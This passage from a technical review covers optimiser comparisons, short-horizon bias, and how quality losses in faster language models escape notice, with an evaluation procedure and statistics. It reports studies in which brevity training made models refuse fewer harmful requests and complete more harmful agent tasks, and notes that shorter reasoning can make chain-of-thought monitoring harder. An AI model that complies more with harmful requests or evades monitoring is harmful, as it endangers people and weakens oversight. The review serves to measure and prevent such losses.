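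The models tested had between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter usually considered efficient. The fastest optimisers, including Muon, all treated weights as matrices. Their speed-up over tuned AdamW was up to 1.4 times for the smallest models and about 1.1 times for the largest. At 1.1 times, an optimiser needs 91 tokens for every 100 that AdamW needs to reach the same loss. Each step can also require nearly 10% more computation, which would cancel most of the saving.

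The ranking depended on how long the models were trained. Muon was best with smaller amounts of text, but two other matrix-based optimisers, Soap and Kron, did better at eight times the usual amount. Loss curves also crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so comparing optimisers halfway through could lead to the wrong choice, as it can with reinforcement learning recipes.

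Another comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested models with 124 to 720 million parameters and ranked Muon lower. According to Wen and colleagues, Muon lost in that comparison to Mars and AdEMAMix, two improved versions of Adam. They attribute the difference largely to batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix reduce gradient noise, which helps more when batches are small. The two teams also tuned learning rates differently.

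These comparisons give no evidence that the speed of matrix-based optimisers leads to a higher final loss. They offer less evidence about the harms seen in the small experiments, because the main measure in Wen's study is average loss on held-out web text. Two models can have the same average loss even if one recalls more rare facts and the other is better at applying a shared rule to new cases.

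### Why short trials choose small learning rates

A developer can have a program tune an optimiser's learning rate or learn the whole update rule, instead of choosing an optimiser by hand. The program trains a model with one version of the rule, measures the loss and adjusts the rule. It may need thousands of trials, so each has to be much shorter than a real training run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short trials favour learning rates that are too small for long runs.

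They used a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum appears to shift at random from step to step, much as it does when each batch contains different examples. Consider one direction with curvature h, so that a large h means a steep bowl, and let θ be the distance from the true minimum at zero. At each step the minimum appears at c, a random value with mean zero and variance σ². SGD with learning rate α then moves θ to

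θ − αh(θ − c).

If A is the expected value of θ² before the step, its value afterwards is

(1 − αh)²A + (αh)²σ².

The part containing A shrinks as the weights approach the minimum, while the part containing σ² is noise that the step adds. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best learning rate for the next step:

α = A / (h(A + σ²)).

Wu's team proved that when there is only one direction, making this greedy choice at every step is also the best plan for a run of any length. The problem arises when directions differ in curvature but share a learning rate. Progress along shallow directions requires a high rate, which keeps adding noise along steep ones.

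Suppose the loss has a steep direction with h = 1 and a shallow one with h = 0.001, and the noise variance in each is 1/h, as in Wu's experiments. After some time at a learning rate of 0.5, noise in the steep direction adds 0.17 to the loss, while the remaining distance in the shallow direction adds 1. The table gives the expected loss, excluding the part that remains even at the true minimum.

| Learning rate from this point | Loss after 100 steps | Loss after 1,000 steps |
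|---|---|---|
| Cut to 0.05 immediately | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Keep at 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Keep at 0.5, then cut to 0.05 for the last 100 of 1,000 steps | 1.07 | 0.42 |

An immediate cut to the learning rate removes most of the noise, so it looks best in a trial of 100 steps. But it also slows progress in the shallow direction tenfold, and by 1,000 steps it is far behind. Keeping the rate high and cutting it near the end gives the lowest final loss. Part of the progress made at a high rate therefore doesn't show in the loss until the rate falls, which may help explain why the pretraining curves crossed late in Wen's experiments.

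This bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, greedy choices of learning rate and momentum are optimal on a quadratic. In the routing task, two solutions had the same training loss, but this bias raises the final training loss, so a full-length run is enough to reveal it.

### Experiments on short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues tested three schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. The schedule fitted to minimise the loss after 250 steps reached a final loss of 4.25. The schedule chosen greedily at each step reached 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached by keeping the learning rate and momentum fixed at their best values. The fitted schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it.

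They then trained a small network on handwritten digits, choosing a learning-rate schedule for each of four trial lengths between 100 and 20,000 steps. When they ran all four schedules for 20,000 steps, the one chosen from 100-step trials had a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one chosen from full-length trials. Differences in classification error were smaller, but even the schedule chosen from 1,000-step trials had noticeably higher test error than those from longer trials.

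Adjusting the learning rate during training caused the same problem. On digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a program that looked five steps ahead soon reduced the rate so far that progress became very slow. A fixed, hand-tuned rate did much better. When the researchers tried removing the noise by using the same batch for all five steps of each look-ahead, the program set rates so high that training became unstable.

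### Learned optimisers and longer training runs

A learned optimiser is usually a small neural network that takes gradients and other information about a training run and outputs updates to the weights. It can acquire short-horizon bias even if it has no explicit learning rate, because its updates can shrink over time in the same way.

One remedy is to account for each decision's long-term effects without simulating a full run every time. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, divide a long training run into short segments and make small random changes to the optimiser in each. Their method adjusts the optimiser after every segment and keeps a running total of the random changes, so that each adjustment can reflect how earlier decisions affected the current loss.

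Another approach, which takes more computation, is to train the optimiser on long runs. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months to train one called VeLO, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI processors for a month. Users tell VeLO how many steps they plan to run, so it can make large updates for most of the run and smaller ones near the end. It needed no tuning on many tasks, but it did worse on runs of more than about 200,000 steps, which were longer than those it was trained on.

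In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) changed how the size of a learned optimiser's updates depends on the width of the network, mainly so that the optimiser would also work on larger networks. To their surprise, the optimisers also remained effective on runs 25 times as long as those used to train them.

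## How can quality fall without being noticed, and which tests reveal it?

Developers usually judge a faster model by its average scores on a few benchmarks. Those scores can stay nearly the same while quality falls if most test problems are easy, if no test covers the property that got worse, or if every test uses the same token budget.

### Averages dominated by easy problems

Suppose 90% of the problems in a benchmark are easy and 10% are hard. Training lowers accuracy on the easy problems from 99% to 98% and on the hard ones from 60% to 30%. The average falls by only 3.9 points, from 95.1% to 91.2%, although the model solves half as many hard problems. A gain on easy problems can hide the loss: if accuracy on easy problems had risen from 94% to 98%, the average would have gone up slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

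*PACE* (2026) proposes a method for shortening reasoning and tests it on MATH500, a benchmark that sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. A version of the model trained without the method's safeguards scored 96% on level 1 but only 7% on level 5, because it had cut steps that hard problems need. A drop this extreme would also lower the overall average, but the average alone would not show which levels the errors were in. With the safeguards, accuracy on the three hardest levels stayed close to the original model's. On level 4, the model scored 79% using 58% fewer tokens than the original, which scored 77%. The method in *ConPress* (2026) shortened easy answers more than hard ones, and accuracy remained largely stable at each of the same five levels.

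Some benchmarks are too easy to reveal a loss of quality. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looked for the smallest limit on thinking that kept at least 95% of a model's unrestricted accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the smallest limit tested, 256 tokens, was enough. On AIME, accuracy never settled, so no limit met the standard. A developer who tested this model only on GSM8K and MATH-500 could train away its ability to think for longer than 256 tokens and see almost no change in its scores.

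### Properties that nobody tests

Papers on shorter reasoning mostly report accuracy and token savings. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested whether shortened models had changed in other ways. They compared each one with the model it came from, using the same prompts, settings and automatic judges. Every model gave one answer per prompt and always chose the most probable next token. There were four benchmarks:

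- HarmBench has 400 harmful requests. The score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels safe, which the researchers treat as refusals.
- AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require planning and the use of tools. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is better.
- FaithEval asks questions that the accompanying text does not answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model says so.
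- MMLU-ProX tests knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.

The widest comparison used Qwen3-8B. One of the methods, L1, uses reinforcement learning to make a model match a length given in the prompt. For a target of b tokens and an answer of L tokens, the reward is

R = 1{correct} − α·|b − L|.

BeConcise only adds the instruction "Be concise." to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. TokenSkip drops tokens from the reasoning. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. Here, the researchers chose pairs in which the better answer was also shorter.

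| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests refused | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy | Harmful agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| BeConcise | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 54.3% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 55.4% |

After L1 training, the model refused 40 fewer of the 400 harmful requests and completed more of the harmful agent tasks, but it did better on the other two benchmarks. TokenSkip mainly reduced multilingual accuracy. The damage also varied with the starting model, so a developer cannot assume that a property preserved when shortening one model's reasoning will be preserved in another. In DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, L1 lowered the refusal rate only from 21.5% to 20.3%, but the share of unanswerable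 questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may refuse less often because training for brevity overwrites some of its earlier safety training, or because shorter reasoning leaves it fewer tokens in which to consider whether a request is harmful. Neither explains the BeConcise result, since BeConcise does not change the weights and lengthened the reasoning on HarmBench from 682 tokens to 880. Refusals still fell by 5.8 points, although some of that could be noise. Shorter reasoning can also accompany better refusals. When the researchers applied DPO to another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, its reasoning on HarmBench shrank from 1,378 tokens to 376, and refusals rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

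The study also lacks control models that received the same training without a length target, so the losses under L1 may come from the additional training itself. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The safety scores depend mainly on one automatic judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 463 of 513 sampled responses, or 90%. The researchers could test only methods with usable public models or reproducible code.

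They offer the DPO version of Qwen3-8B as evidence that a model can reason more briefly without large losses elsewhere. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it used 19.3% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate than the original. Refusals fell by 3.8 points, compared with ten under L1, and the other three scores in the table changed by less than one point. But DPO shortened the reasoning on HarmBench by only 5%, compared with 19% for L1, so some of DPO's advantage may come from milder compression. On harder problems, the model's reasoning became longer than the original's, by 4.5% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025, and it solved one fewer question on each.

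Combining quality and length in one number can hide a loss even from someone who has measured it. Zeng and colleagues propose the score

E = (Q/Q₀)²·√(L₀/L),

where Q is the quality and L the length after compression, and Q₀ and L₀ are the original values. A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. Under L1, Qwen3-8B scores 0.81 on HarmBench, a clear loss. A shortened version of another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, also refused ten points fewer harmful requests, at 54.2% instead of 64.2%. Because its reasoning was only half as long, it scores 1.02. The paper recommends reporting the original scores as well, and this example shows why.

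### What a reader can learn from shorter reasoning

People can read a model's chain of thought to understand its answer or check for misbehaviour, but accuracy tests do not measure how useful it is for either purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor this way. It also said that training could make monitoring harder, for example by limiting the length of reasoning.

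In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three models to reason more briefly. In most cases, the reasoning became a poorer guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the models had become less consistent. Even a complete explanation of one answer would have been less useful for predicting the next. In a few cases, the reasoning became much shorter without becoming less informative.

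A reader could usually still tell from the reasoning when something in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, had influenced the answer. In some tests, this became noticeably harder when the reasoning was far shorter than the original model's. The absolute length mattered less than the length relative to the original, so a developer cannot choose one minimum length that is safe for every model.

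Short reasoning can also contain a larger share of padding. Of the methods that *Drop the Act* (2026) compared on a programming benchmark, a length penalty produced the shortest reasoning, but a larger share of it came after the model had settled on its answer.

### Tests at a single budget

The best model at one output limit may not be the best at another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 92.3%, and Llama was no longer in the top two. On GPQA, the smallest model came first at 512 tokens. It scored 21.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, because answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong.

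Cut-off answers can also determine which model ranks first at the largest budget. With 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, GPT-OSS scored highest overall because it finished more often, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest, with 86.7%, on the problems that all four models finished. The overall ranking is useful to an operator who has to enforce that limit, and the ranking on finished problems is useful to one who can raise it. However, problems that every model finishes tend to be easier, so the second ranking may not hold for the rest.

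The paper's conclusion that models overthink at higher token limits is less convincing. Even after setting aside cut-off answers, the researchers found that models answered 3% to 19% of problems correctly at one limit but incorrectly at a higher one, depending on the model and benchmark. But the models always chose the most probable token, and a limit has no effect until a model reaches it. A model that finishes in 400 tokens under a limit of 512 should write exactly the same answer under a limit of 1,024. Unless the limit also changed the prompt, variation in the software or hardware that ran the models is a more likely explanation.

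A high limit may also have little effect on a model. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at the medium reasoning setting averaged 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Results therefore need to include the tokens used as well as the limit. Among the six models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, average use without a tight limit ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens. A limit of 8,000 would leave many of the most concise model's answers unchanged but cut off many of the most verbose model's.

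### Three changes to Claude Code

Developers can also lose quality through changes made after training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the assistant less intelligent |
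| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a fault | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 April | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the model's weights did not change. The case is therefore evidence about how developers detect a loss of quality, not about how training for speed affects a model.

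Anthropic reduced the default effort because the assistant sometimes thought for so long that its interface seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the trade-off worthwhile, but users disagreed. They could have selected high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. InfoQ says that internal tests caught none of the three problems, but by Anthropic's own account they showed this loss of intelligence, and the company misjudged how much it mattered.

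The second change was meant to make resuming a session faster and cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the assistant gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier decisions. Each deletion also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes made users reach their usage limits sooner.

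The fault passed code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that started a new session each time could not reveal it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an instruction for the assistant to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

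The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes.

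Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and that more of its staff will use the public version. It also says it will put changes that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and release them gradually. A gradual release lets a developer compare users with and without the change at the same time, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a decline.

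### A test procedure

A developer who wants to know whether a faster model has lost quality can test it in five steps:

1. Compare it with the original model and with a control that received the same training without pressure for speed. Use the same prompts, sampling settings, software and hardware for all three. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that one model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8% across five computer clusters.
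2. Report results separately for easy and hard problems. The benchmark's own levels can define the groups, or the original model's success rate on each problem can.
3. Test at several token budgets, from a tight one to one that neither model often reaches. Record the tokens used and the share of answers cut off at each.
4. Sample many answers to each problem and compare pass@k up to the largest practical k. This can reveal the losses in coverage that reinforcement learning sometimes causes.
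5. Measure properties that the reward did not score, such as refusal of harmful requests, recognition of unanswerable questions, performance in other languages and the readability of the reasoning. Report each one separately.

If the second step groups problems by the original model's success rate, the developer should measure that rate on a separate set of answers. Otherwise, a problem the original model failed by bad luck will count as hard, and the same failure will lower that model's score on the hard group. The faster model will then look better by comparison, which can hide a loss of quality.

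A model can pass the fourth step even after its reasoning has been substantially shortened. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each AIME 2025 question from a model before and after compression. The two pass@k curves were almost the same from k = 1 to k = 128, so the shorter reasoning did not noticeably narrow coverage, at least on those 30 questions.

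### How many problems a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real loss. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate it for language models. If two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ each answer n independent problems once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

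When both rates are near 70%, the standard error of their difference is about √(0.42/n). Researchers often treat a difference of two standard errors as the smallest that is unlikely to be due to chance. The table applies this threshold to benchmarks of four common sizes and to a larger set.

| Problems per model | One standard error of the difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME) | 12 points | 24 points |
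| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 4.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,900 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

A three-point difference therefore equals two standard errors only when each model is tested on about 1,900 independent problems. Even then, the test would miss a true three-point loss about half the time, because chance shrinks the measured difference as often as it enlarges it. Detecting such a loss 80% of the time takes about 3,700 problems per model.

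Testing both models on the same problems and comparing their scores problem by problem reduces this number. A problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. In an example from Miller, 969 problems are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores and no randomness in individual answers.

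When answers do vary, sampling several per problem lets a test detect smaller differences. In another of Miller's examples, a test of 198 problems can reliably detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per problem and 7.5 points with ten. Even unlimited sampling would only reduce this to about 6.6 points, because the choice of problems also adds random variation.

Repeated runs matter most on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they retested several small models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the range of the original model's own variation,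 and variation that large can also hide a loss.

However, sampling 64 answers to each of 30 AIME questions gives a less precise score than testing 1,920 separate problems, because repeated answers to one question are not independent problems. The same applies to translations of one question. On a mathematics benchmark with each problem in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when grouping the translations and 0.86 when treating them as separate problems.

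Dividing a benchmark by difficulty leaves fewer problems in each group. If the example at the start of this section had 500 problems, 50 would be hard. The fall from 60% to 30% on those would be about three standard errors, so the test would probably reveal it. A fall from 60% to 50% would be only about one standard error, so the test could easily miss it. To detect a fall that small, a developer needs more hard problems.

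Testing many properties creates the opposite risk, of finding losses that don't exist. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The correction also makes real losses harder to detect, so developers who use it need more test problems.

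Quality may have fallen even when a test finds no statistically significant difference. If two models both score 70% on 500 problems and the analysis does not compare their answers problem by problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.7 to +5.7 points. The faster model could be five points worse and still produce that result. Anyone who claims that a speed-up did not reduce quality should therefore report the largest loss the test could not rule out.
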